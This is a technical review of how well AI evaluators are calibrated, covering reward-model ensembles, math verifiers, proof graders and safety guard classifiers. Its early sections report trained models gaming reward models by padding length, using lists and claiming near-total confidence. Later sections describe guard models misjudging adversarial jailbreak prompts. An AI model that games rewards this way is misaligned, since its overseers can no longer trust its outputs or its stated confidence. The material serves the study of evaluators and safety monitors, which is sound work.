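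But the trained language models still exploited errors that all members shared. In a helpfulness test, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. In each case, all five members of the ensemble scored the change as an improvement. When all five give the same inflated score, the variance is zero, so a variance penalty has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where reinforcement learning can take a model.

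The type of labels may partly explain why Coste and colleagues' results were more hopeful. Their labels came from a gold model with random errors added, so they contained no consistent bias for every ensemble member to learn. In the human data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and reinforcement learning greatly magnified this difference.

Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the overall level of the rewards for a prompt is arbitrary, so one ensemble member might score every answer to it 5 points lower than the others do. The worst-case rule would then use only that member's ranking. They avoided this by adding a small penalty, η(r_chosen + r_rejected)², which pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

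### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a developer should optimise against a reward model trained on M comparisons. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and any method that uses the comparisons can gain at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Within these assumptions, no ensemble or calibration method can do better. Once K reaches about log(pM), further optimisation can't help, so more data should come with more optimisation. For best-of-n, the bound suggests up to ten times as many samples for ten times as many comparisons. The gain they can prove is achievable grows with log(p√M) instead, which would support only about three times as many.

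One experiment tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score over n up to 8,192 grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted with an R² of 0.992, and log M fitted almost as well at 0.990, compared with 0.803 for √M. The experiment used no human labels and trained no language model against the proxies.

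Developers can also replace out-of-date calibration data by collecting new comparisons during training and retraining the reward model on the language model's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimisation into k such rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score if the coefficients a and b stayed the same from round to round, an assumption they did not test.

There is little direct evidence, even from 2025 and 2026, on whether better-calibrated rewards improve training. The gains that Balashankar and colleagues reported in 2025 came from replacing rewards with ranks, which does not match the rewards to human preferences. The 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues did not vary the calibration of the proxies. A more direct test would be to train a language model on the same reward model with and without calibration within prompts, and have people compare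 the results.

### Rewards for sounding confident

Some reward models also give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10 to answers from RewardBench. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently scored the one with a confidence of 7 to 10 above the one with 0 to 3, even if the answer was bad. When the worse of two different answers had high stated confidence and the better one had low, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the added lines.

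To see what this does in training, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO in four ways and asked each model for an answer and its confidence. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Average confidence is estimated as accuracy plus ECE, as it was for the judges on JudgeBench.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
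| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.589 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% | 0.557 |
| Corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 0.046 | 82% | 0.584 |

In the third row, training used the original reward model, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence. The trained model then claimed almost complete confidence on nearly every question, and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The same happened on the other five tests when the model answered without reasoning first.

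Ordinary PPO, without the requests, had a much smaller effect. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, but for Llama the ECE fell in nine of their twelve tests. Confidence usually rose slightly, and accuracy rose more.

The first correction fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence, using the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

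The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the answer to get r̂, and calculates the reward as

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and Δ is a running average of recent scores. If Δ is 2, an answer that scores 1 gets a reward of 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 with a confidence of 0.1.

This formula is linear in s, so the model does best by stating complete confidence when it expects an above-average score and zero confidence when it expects a below-average one, rather than an honest probability. The squared-error reward in *Judging with Confidence*, by contrast, is highest at the true probability. The correction still lowered the ECE in the table, mainly by lowering average confidence, but discrimination was no better than before PPO. Neither correction clearly improved the answers. On MT-Bench, Llama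 scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 with the corrected reward model and 7.87 with the corrected calculation.

Rewards for confident wording don't always damage a model's calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for 750 steps with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers and a bonus for words that express certainty. The model's ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.38). The training was short, and Qwen had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample replies before training. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, so the test could have missed a change in the confidence the model expresses in words.

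## Whether mathematical verifiers know how likely a solution is to be right

Mathematics offers a clear test of an evaluator's confidence, because a program can compare a solution's final answer with a key. The test is harder to define for an unfinished solution, and harder still for a proof, which has no final answer to compare.

Verifiers learn from different kinds of label. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) trained the GSM8K outcome verifier on whether the final answer was right. Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a process verifier on human judgements of individual steps. Math-Shepherd (2023) labelled steps automatically, by having a language model finish each partial solution several times and a program count how many of the completions reached the right answer. Park and colleagues say such automatic labels locate mistakes somewhat less precisely, though verifiers trained on them still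 improve results.

### Two meanings of a step score

A verifier trained on human labels learns to estimate whether a step is correct, while one trained on how often continuations from a step reach the right answer learns to estimate the solver's chance of success from that point. These two probabilities can differ greatly. A solver that opens a very hard problem with a sensible definition has taken a correct step, but it may reach the right answer only one time in a hundred. After an arithmetic slip, which is a wrong step, a solver may notice and fix the error more than half the time.

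The probability of reaching the right answer from a partial solution also depends on the solver. After the same four correct steps, a small model might succeed 30% of the time and a large one 90% of the time. The verifier receives only the problem and the steps, so it gives both models the same score, which must be wrong for at least one of them. A process verifier that predicts this probability can therefore be calibrated only for a particular solver with particular settings.

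*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well verifiers trained to predict whether a solution will end correctly can find wrong steps. The test used about 27,000 steps that people had marked in solutions to problems with images, and a step counted as correct if its score was above 0.8. The F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was between 59.8% and 62.2% for four verifiers. The threshold probably explains part of this weak result, because a correct step in a problem that the solver usually fails should have a low success probability and would be marked as wrong.

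### From step scores to a score for the solution

If each of a solution's ten steps scores 0.95, the product of the scores is 0.60, while the minimum and the average are both 0.95. Whether the product, the minimum or the average estimates the chance that the solution is right depends on what the scores mean.

The product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. If each score concerns its step alone, the product is exact only if errors occur independently. Errors often cluster, because one misreading of the problem can cause errors in several steps. For ten steps that each have a 0.95 chance of being correct, the product is 0.60, but the true chance that all are correct can range from 0.50, if errors never occur together, to 0.95, the minimum of the step scores, if they always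 do. The product also falls with length, to 0.36 for twenty steps at 0.95, so a search that ranks by product favours short solutions even when the steps of long ones are just as sound.

Success probabilities do not need to be combined, because the score after the last step already estimates the probability that the whole solution is right. Multiplying them would count the same doubt repeatedly. For the scores to be consistent with one another, if the current score is 0.6, the scores after the next step must average 0.6 over the steps that the solver might write. If scores rise on average as solutions get longer, some of them are miscalibrated, and a developer can check this without an answer key.

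Qiao and colleagues average the step scores to choose between finished solutions. An average can rank solutions well, but it isn't the probability that a solution is right. In one of their examples, the step score drops from 0.977 to 0.041 at the first wrong step. If that were the last of ten steps and the other nine had scored 0.977, the average would still be 0.88.

### Measuring success by finishing the solution

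To measure success probabilities directly, Park and colleagues had a solver write eight solutions to each problem. After every step of every solution, they had the same solver finish the problem from that point eight times and took the share of correct endings as the success probability at that step. Eight endings give a rough estimate, with a standard error of 18 percentage points if the true probability is 0.5.

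The study used six small solvers, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and mainly one verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had led the open models of its size on a benchmark of process verifiers. The test problems were MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 60 much harder problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The verifier's scores were mostly too high. It scored many partial solutions close to 1 even though the solver almost never finished them correctly.

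The table gives the ECE in percentage points, before and after the correction that Park and colleagues propose.

| Solver | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 15.5 | 14.1 | 40.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 13.1 | 9.1 | 47.6 | 7.6 |
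| R1-Distill-Qwen | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the verifier overestimates the chance of success most for weak solvers and hard problems. On MATH500, the error is indeed largest for the two Llama models, which solve the fewest problems. On AIME, however, the error is smallest for Llama 3.2 1B, which solves 0.4% of the problems, and largest for R1-Distill-Qwen, which solves 14%. Perhaps the verifier gives high scores to the R1 models' long, fluent reasoning even when the answer is wrong.

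The improvement to 0.4 points on AIME is less impressive than it looks. Llama 3.2 1B almost never solves these problems, so a verifier that scored all of its partial solutions zero would also have an error of about 0.4 points.

To isolate overconfidence, Park and colleagues also report a one-sided Brier score, the average of

max(score − success rate, 0)².

The one-sided Brier score counts only overestimates, so a verifier's score of 0.9 adds 0.16 when the solver succeeds half the time, and a score of 0.5 adds nothing when the solver succeeds 90% of the time. For R1-Distill-Qwen on AIME, the ordinary Brier score was 0.414 and the one-sided score was 0.402, so overestimates made up 97% of the squared error. The one-sided score is useful only alongside the ordinary one, because a verifier that always answered zero would get a perfect one-sided score.

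### Why a single correction curve fails

Park and colleagues first tried standard calibration methods, fitting temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin) on 500 problems from the MATH training set. These methods helped with solvers such as Llama 3.2 1B, whose success the verifier overestimated almost everywhere, but did poorly on AIME.

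Each of these methods computes a probability from the score alone, regardless of the problem. If the verifier gives 0.9 to a step in an easy problem that the solver gets right 85% of the time, and also to a step in an AIME problem that the solver gets right 5% of the time, both steps must end up with the same probability. Temperature scaling also cannot lower a score like 0.9 past 0.5, and most success rates on AIME are far below that.

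Park and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the verifier on the measured success rates, so that the correction could depend on the type of problem and how far the solution had progressed. They trained few parameters, only a small LoRA adapter in every fourth layer and a new output layer. A single run of the network gives both the original and the corrected scores.

The correction needs no human labels, but it needs a lot of computing. With 500 problems, eight solutions per problem, 20 steps per solution and eight endings per step, the solver has to generate 640,000 endings. If an ending is half a solution long on average, that is about as much text as 320,000 full solutions. A developer who changes the solver has to generate new endings.

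### How many attempts a problem needs

The main use that Park and colleagues have in mind is adaptive sampling, which means giving hard problems more attempts than easy ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least one correct attempt with probability C, the solver needs

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

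attempts, rounded up. For a 95% target, a verifier score of 0.5 gives 4.3, so the solver makes 5 attempts. If the true probability is 0.2, five attempts include a correct one only 67% of the time, and the target takes 14. The cost of the error is lopsided. Had the verifier given 0.2 when the truth was 0.5, the solver would have made nine unnecessary attempts and still met the target.

Even a calibrated score can lead to too few attempts to reach a target success rate. A verifier might give a score of 0.5 to every problem in a group where the solver succeeds 20% of the time on half the problems and 80% on the rest. That score is perfectly calibrated for the group, and it leads to five attempts on each problem, which is more than the easy problems need and too few for the hard ones. The solver then gets at least one correct solution on nearly all of the easy problems but only 67% of the hard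 ones, or about 84% overall.

Park and colleagues therefore train the verifier to output a cautious estimate, a value that the true success probability exceeds in most similar cases. The method is quantile regression. For a quantile β, a score r and a measured success rate s, the loss is

β · max(0, s − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − s).

With β = 0.1, a score that is too high by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.18, and one that is too low by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.02. The average loss is lowest when 10% of success rates fall below the score. In the group above, the 10% quantile is 0.2, which leads to 14 attempts on every problem and meets the 95% target on the hard half. The fine-tuned verifier has three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The errors in the table come from the 50% output.

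The rough labels make the 10% output too low. If a solver's true success probability is 25%, all eight endings fail about 10% of the time, so the 10% quantile of the measured rates is zero. The formula then gives the maximum number of attempts, although 17 would be enough for a 99% target.

### What the calibrated scores saved

In the main test, the solver could make up to 64 attempts per problem, with a target of 99% and β = 0.1. The verifier scored each problem before the solver had written anything, and that score determined how many attempts the solver made. The final answer was the attempt ranked highest by the verifier's original scores, since ranking needs no calibration. The last column gives the share of the 64 attempts that the calibrated method used.

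| Problems and solver | One attempt | 64 attempts | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, calibrated | Attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 63.8% |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| MATH500, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23.4% |
| MATH500, R1-Distill-Qwen | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31.3% |
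| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96.4% |

With the original scores, adaptive sampling made an average of 1.04 attempts per MATH500 problem. At a 99% target, the formula gives a single attempt only when the score is at least 0.99, so the verifier must have scored at least 96% of the problems that high. It did so whether the solver succeeded 23% or 80% of the time, and accuracy was the same as with one attempt. The scores may be so extreme because a verifier trained to score steps has little information before the first step.

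Calibration lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 0.7 to 2.2 points across the six solvers and reduced the number of attempts by 36% to 77%. The method used about a quarter as many attempts on the easiest of the five difficulty levels as on the hardest. For R1-Distill-Qwen it saved about 44 attempts per problem, so the solver would have to work through roughly 7,000 problems before the savings made up for the computation used to produce the calibration data.

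On AIME the calibrated scores were low nearly everywhere, and the method used over 90% of the 64 attempts for every solver. Its accuracy should therefore have been close to the accuracy with all 64, but for R1-Distill-Qwen it was almost nine points lower. The figure for 64 attempts seems to come from a single run on 60 problems, which gives it a standard error of about six points, so the AIME results can't show how calibration affects accuracy.

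The benefit of calibration also depends on the verifier. With the Math-Shepherd verifier's original scores, Llama 3.1 8B made 5.5 attempts per MATH500 problem and solved 54.2% of the problems. Calibration tripled the number of attempts but raised the share solved only to 54.5%. Park and colleagues call calibration crucial for adaptive sampling. Their results support this for the Qwen verifier, whose original scores were extreme, but for Math-Shepherd they support it mainly with the weakest solver.

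Changing n, the number of attempts, does not help when the verifier is poor at picking correct ones. The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct and assumes that the verifier will pick it. A third verifier, ReasonEval, was fairly well calibrated without recalibration but poor at picking. With R1-Distill-Qwen as the solver, the attempt ReasonEval picked from 64 was right 62.8% of the time, while a single attempt was right 75.6% of the time. The Qwen verifier was much worse calibrated, but its much better discrimination made it a better candidate for recalibration.

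Park and colleagues also use conformal prediction to prove that the probability that the solver produces a correct attempt is at least C(1 − β̃), where β̃ is at least β and depends on the calibration set. With C = 0.99 and β̃ = 0.1, this lower bound is 89%. The proof assumes unlimited attempts and new problems from the same source as the calibration problems, so it doesn't cover AIME.

In beam search, the same formula decides how many partial solutions to keep. Suppose each one gets eight extensions, the target is 99%, and the two highest cautious scores are 0.30 and 0.26. Keeping only the best gives 8 attempts, but a score of 0.30 requires 13. Keeping two gives 16, which is enough for a score of 0.26, so the search drops the rest. On MATH500, this method used 33% to 90% as many attempts as an ordinary beam search. With R1-Distill-Llama, it used 36% as many and solved 83.2% of the problems,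 against 70.2% for the ordinary search. The ordinary search may have done worse because each extra candidate is another chance for the verifier to overrate a bad step. Each result comes from one run, and the search used the verifier only at every fifth step to save time.

### Separating the verifier's error from a change of solver

Qiao and colleagues split the error of a process verifier into two parts. Let r be the verifier's score, q₁ the success probability of the model that generated the training labels, and q₂ that of the model now solving the problem. Then

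r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

If the verifier gives 0.75 where the labelling model succeeds 70% of the time and the current solver succeeds 30% of the time, its error is 0.45. Imperfect training accounts for 0.05 of that, and the other 0.40 would remain even if the verifier had learned its labels perfectly. In tests on problems with images, errors centred on zero when the labels and the test came from the same source, and shifted upwards when a weaker model with 2 billion parameters solved the problems.

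The verifier BayesianPRM is an ensemble of 20 small output layers on one shared network. It treats each layer as a hypothesis about the success probability and combines the layers' scores in two stages.

1. A small network assigns each layer a weight, and learns to favour layers that explain held-out counts of correct endings. If 12 of 16 endings were correct, a score of 0.75 makes that count about 37 times as probable as a score of 0.95 does.
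2. The method multiplies each weight by exp(−score / 0.05) and rescales the weights to add up to one, which favours low scores.

With equal weights after the first stage, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.77. The second stage lowers the result to 0.60, almost the same as taking the minimum. If all three layers give 0.9, the result stays at 0.9.

That last case exposes a weakness in the second stage, which is supposed to correct for a weaker solver. Every layer learns from the same labels and so inherits the labelling model's higher success rate. Qiao and colleagues add a different fixed random network to each layer to make the layers disagree more. They acknowledge that the second stage corrects errors in only one direction, and that the right strength for it varies with the dataset and the solver.

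The table shows averages over four benchmarks. The solver is InternVL3-8B, an open model that reads images. BetaPRM is an earlier verifier that predicts a Beta distribution over success probabilities instead of a single value.

| Verifier | Brier score | One-sided Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
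| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.186 | 56.5% |

BayesianPRM was better calibrated on every measure, although its ECE of 0.186 is still large. Its accuracy was 1.5 points higher than the standard verifier's. A single attempt by the solver was right 51.8% of the time. BetaPRM had worse calibration than the standard verifier but slightly higher accuracy, so better calibration doesn't reliably lead to better choices. The success rates in this test also depend on another evaluator, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that decided whether each ending matched the answer key.

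Matching the labels to the solver improved BayesianPRM's calibration further. In a second experiment, InternVL3-8B itself generated the labels for a fifth of the data, and learning the layer weights from these labels reduced BayesianPRM's ECE from 0.186 to 0.126. Park and colleagues' quantile method, fitted on the same labels, had an ECE of 0.187. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression had ECEs of 0.290 and 0.280, worse than the uncorrected standard verifier in the table, though that verifier was trained on the whole dataset instead of four-fifths of it.

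### Graders of whole proofs

Many problems ask for a proof, which a program can't check against an answer key. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as graders. They planted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This produced 48 flawed proofs, and two experts gave each one a mark from 0 to 7.

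The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so being four points off counts 16 times as much as being one point off. The two experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, and without these the best model reached 0.53.

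The graders give marks out of seven rather than probabilities, so the study measures bias, the average of the model's mark minus the experts' mark. The table shows the four graders whose bias is reported in the main comparison. Each grader received the reference solution and marking scheme, and its mark was the majority vote over 16 replies. The typical error is the root mean squared error, and the next column estimates what it would be after subtracting the grader's average bias from every mark.

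| Grader | Bias | Typical error | Error without bias | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | 2.13 | 2.04 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.38 | 2.50 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | 3.04 | 2.44 | 0.30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.15 | 3.05 | 2.16 | 0.28 |

Three of the four graders leaned towards accepting flawed proofs, while the most accurate one was slightly too strict. Shifting the marks by a constant would remove about half of Kimi's squared error, but all four graders would still have typical errors above two points, whereas the experts typically differed from each other by 1.09 points. Most of the remaining error comes from poor discrimination between better and worse proofs.

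Voting hardly changed the bias. Kimi's was +2.24 with one reply and +2.15 with 16. The replies were sampled at a low temperature, so they differed little and had the same bias.

Whether a grader marks too high or too low also depends on what its prompt includes. On artificially generated proofs, a version of Qwen3.5-27B that didn't reason before answering gave 1.54 points too many when the prompt included the reference solution and marking scheme, and 3.40 points too few when it included neither. A user therefore can't correct a grader's marks with a bias measured under a different prompt.

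Ospanov and colleagues reduce the grader's upward bias by having the model defend every possible mark from 0 to 7. The model then scores the defences for fairness, one at a time, from 1 to 5. A bandit algorithm, which balances trying every option against returning to the promising ones, chooses which defence to score next, and the model awards the mark whose defence has the best record. With 16 rounds, each defence is scored once in the first eight. Gemini's bias fell from +1.38 to +0.34 and its kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Kimi's bias fell to +0.20, but its typical error was still 2.65. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a new theorem doesn't have.

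The choice of proofs probably makes the graders look more lenient than they would be on ordinary work. Each flawed proof began as a correct one, so most of its text is sound, and a careless reader would give it a high mark. Typical failed attempts by students or language models may be easier to recognise. The sample is also small, with 48 proofs of only six problems. Even so, the bias of +1.38 is more than four times its standard error if the proofs are treated as independent.

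### Systems that certify or decline

A verifier can certify some solutions and decline the rest instead of scoring every one, which is a form of selective evaluation. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one such system, Theoria, with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. One model rewrites the solution as a chain of steps and justifies each step with a citation, a calculation or a fact from the problem. Other models judge the steps. If they reject a step, the system can repair the chain or record an extra convention, such as a choice of units, that makes the step acceptable.

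The results below are for the strongest configuration. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and precision is the share of certified answers that matched the key.

| Problems | Accuracy without verification | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 (100 problems) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

The AIME precision is based on 19 certificates, of which 18 were right. On GPQA, 52 of the 54 certificates that needed no added convention matched the answer key, as did 40 of the 51 that relied on one. A user could assign about 96% confidence to the first kind and 78% to the second, although the 105 certificates cover only 47 different questions.

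Voting, a simpler method, did nearly as well as the verifier. Gupta and colleagues had the solver answer each GPQA question eight times, which used about as many output tokens as the verifier, and accepted an answer when enough of the replies agreed. At the verifier's coverage of 35%, 82.9% of the accepted answers were right. The 4.8-point difference between the methods has a 95% interval from −8.2 to +18.5, so it doesn't show which is better. With 30 replies and about 1.5 times the verifier's total tokens, voting reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage.

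A missing certificate is weak evidence that a solution is wrong. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 12 ended in execution errors. Of the other 88, 52 failed before reaching a judge because the system couldn't build a valid chain of steps. On AIME, 69 of 90 attempts ended in execution errors and only two in a recorded decline. On GPQA, if the system had certified only the solver's first answers, about 39% of the answers it left uncertified would have been right.

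A certificate also doesn't establish that the reasoning is sound. Gupta and colleagues had outside language models audit the 105 certified GPQA chains without the answer key. The auditors accepted 61.0% to 67.6% of the chains, depending on how the researchers combined their verdicts, although 87.6% of the answers were right. In 25 cases, one auditor rejected the chain behind an answer that matched the key. No person checked these rejections, and the auditors saw a shortened version of each chain, so some of the rejections may be mistakes.

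Open models were poor auditors. They accepted about 89% to 94% of the chains, and their chance-corrected agreement with one another was close to zero. Two auditors that each accepted 90% of the chains at random would agree on 82% of them, so high agreement between such auditors is not evidence that the proofs are valid.

### What formal proof checking settles

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and definitions. If the proof passes, the formal theorem is true unless the kernel has a bug, so no confidence score is needed.

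The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem matches the original problem, and Gupta and colleagues note that someone has to compare the two. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad is easy to mistranslate. It asks for a proof that, for given k and d, some number N exists such that, for every odd n above N, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are all greater than d. If the translator lets N depend on n, the theorem becomes trivial, because choosing N = n leaves no case to prove. The kernel would still accept the proof. If a language model translates statements correctly 95% of the time, a formal proof justifies about 95% confidence that the original claim is true, but someone has to measure the model's translation accuracy to get that figure.

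A failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one. Suppose 60% of a solver's proofs are correct, and a translator formalises half of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. Of every 100 proofs, 30 pass. The other 70 include 30 correct proofs, so a proof that fails still has a 43% chance of being correct.

Computer algebra can check individual calculations in an informal solution, but not the argument that connects them. A proof assistant's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, so a proof with one unjustified lemma, which might earn five points out of seven at an Olympiad, fails just like one that is wrong from the first line.

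## How safety classifiers are calibrated and where their thresholds are set

A safety classifier can flag a harmless message, so that a user with an ordinary question gets a refusal, or pass a harmful one, which the chatbot may then answer. An operator balances these two errors by choosing a threshold on the classifier's score. A sensible choice depends on how often messages with a given score are actually harmful in the operator's own traffic.

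### Reading the score from the label tokens

Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to answer one fixed question. The prompt contains a safety policy, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. The guard writes a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it usually names a category of harm. The score, P(unsafe), is calculated from the logits of the two label tokens alone, using the same formula as for a judge that chooses between A and B. If the guard gives "unsafe" a raw probability of 6% and "safe" 2%, the score is 6 / (6 + 2), or 75%. By default the guard flags a message when P(unsafe) is above 50%. Its confidence is the probability of the label it chose, so a message with a P(unsafe) of 3% counts as "safe" with 97% confidence.

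### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) applied this formula to nine open guard models and 12 public datasets. They left out commercial moderation services because users can't interpret their scores as probabilities. All nine models can judge chatbots' replies, and six can also judge users' prompts. The table gives the ECE of seven of the models, in percent. The adversarial columns cover a set of prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards and the replies to those prompts.

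| Guard model | Prompts, average | Replies, average | Adversarial prompts | Replies to adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | 22.0 | 19.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 | 34.9 | 13.1 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8 | – | 19.8 |
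| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 | – | 12.9 |

WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies. The classifiers were usually overconfident. On one set of test prompts, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts.

ECE on prompts varied widely between datasets, from 4.4% to 33.8% for WildGuard and from 9.0% to 68.1% for Llama-Guard. Llama-Guard's worst result came from 239 prompts that are all harmful, so if it was overconfident throughout, it missed at least 68% of them. Differences in policy may explain part of this. For example, that dataset includes requests for copyrighted text, which not every guard's policy forbids. Liu and colleagues compared only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" because the guards' categories differ, but a guard and a dataset can still disagree about what is unsafe.

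On the adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that an accurate guard can still be unreliable. The two figures are hard to reconcile. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The other 21 points or more would have to come from underconfidence in correct verdicts. But softening WildGuard's scores with temperature scaling slightly lowered its ECE on these prompts, which suggests overconfidence. One of the figures may therefore be wrong, or the two may have been computed on different verdicts.

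The guards' calibration error also varied with the model that wrote the reply. Liu and colleagues divided the replies to adversarial prompts into ten groups by the model that wrote them, with 33 to 69 replies in each. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala, an older chatbot. Llama-Guard 2's was 5.8% on Qwen and 39.4% on Zephyr. Groups this small produce noisy estimates, but noise alone is unlikely to cause gaps of about 30 points. Llama-Guard, trained on replies from Llama models, did best on Llama 2 (10.5%) and worst on Solar (49.4%). Guards trained on replies from many chatbots had lower calibration error on average, but WildGuard is one of these guards and its error still varied widely. An operator who replaces the chatbot behind a guard should therefore expect the guard's calibration to change.

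Some guard models also classify the user's prompt when they should be classifying the reply. When Liu and colleagues replaced every reply with a single space, Llama-Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% if the prompt was safe and 16.4% if it was unsafe. An empty reply can't be harmful, so the model was largely classifying the prompt.

### What recalibration repaired

Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless questions are worded like harmful ones, and used that temperature on every other dataset. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on replies by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards. It raised the ECE of the ninth, MD-Judge, which was the best calibrated, from 11.4% to 14.5%. On prompts, it changed most averages by less than a point. In a further test, a temperature fitted on 100 examples from the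 same collection as the test data worked better than the one from XSTest.

WildGuard was the only classifier whose average ECE on prompts rose under contextual calibration, the correction based on an empty input. Given a single space, WildGuard answers "safe" with a probability of 99.5%, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, and any prompt with an original P(unsafe) above 0.5% is flagged. This lowered WildGuard's ECE on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, from 4.4% to 0.2% and from 6.3% to 0.1%, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a dataset where most prompts are harmless.

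A related method, batch calibration, uses the guard's average output on a batch of unlabelled messages in place of its output on an empty input. On 100 prompts that were all harmful, it raised Llama-Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%, because it removed part of the guard's correct tendency to answer "unsafe" as if it were a bias. Both results depend on the share of harmful messages in the test, which ranged from 13% to 100% across the datasets.

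### Guards released since

All nine guards date from 2024 or earlier. Newer guards have shown lower errors, though each measurement uses different test data. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a training method meant to keep a guard's verdict stable when a text is paraphrased. On BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot replies, the method cut the ECE of Llama Guard 3 models by 35 to 40%, but the 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of 22.9%. The Granite Guardian models were better calibrated to begin with and remained so after the training.

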